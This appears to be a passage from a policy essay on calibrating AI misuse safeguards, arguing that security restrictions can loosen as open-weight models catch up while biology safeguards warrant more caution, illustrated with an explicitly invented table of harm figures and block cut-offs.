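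Developers may have to tighten safeguards again. If a new model jumped ahead in exploit development, as Mythos Preview did, the open-weight models available then would no longer be a fair comparison, and the developer would need to restrict the new skill until defenders had used it.

### Why biology needs more caution

A new vaccine or treatment takes much longer to develop than a software update, and people have to manufacture it and give it to patients one by one. Governments could use a delay to improve disease surveillance or the screening of orders for risky materials, but a few months would not remove the underlying weakness.

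The same loss of protection can therefore call for different responses. Suppose an open-weight model removes 90% of the extra harm that a restricted model could do, and count a wrongful block as 1 unit of damage. These harm figures are invented:

| Field | Extra harm from misuse | Cut-off before | Cut-off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,000 → 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Biology | 1,000,000 → 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

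A security request with a 0.5% chance of being misuse that was once blocked is now allowed, but a biology request with only a 0.01% chance is still blocked, even though the safeguard has lost 90% of its value.

The best argument for relaxing safeguards in biology is that they hinder medical research. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet its blocks still cover much of professional drug development. If a downloadable model gave a weapons maker the same help, blocking researchers would delay treatments without protecting anyone. The large novice trial also suggests that information from 2025 models was not enough to get most beginners through difficult laboratory work.

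But it is hard to show that a downloadable model gives the same help as a closed one. Equal scores on a saturated virology test would not show it, and the expert studies that might are rare. Open-weight developers can also filter dangerous biology out of their training data, so their model could match a closed one in general capability and still lack that knowledge. How far open-weight models lag in general capability, or on security tasks, is therefore a poor guide to when biology safeguards stop working.

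Mistakes in biology are also harder to reverse. A company that relaxes its safeguards too early can restore its classifier, but it can't take back advice that someone has already received. If it relaxes them too late, researchers lose time, though a verification programme can reduce that loss.

For now, the better way to relax biology safeguards is to widen verified access and keep improving how the classifier handles ordinary medical questions. The case for lifting the remaining blocks would be stronger if a controlled study found that trained biologists did a harmless but demanding task equally well with an open-weight model and with the restricted one.
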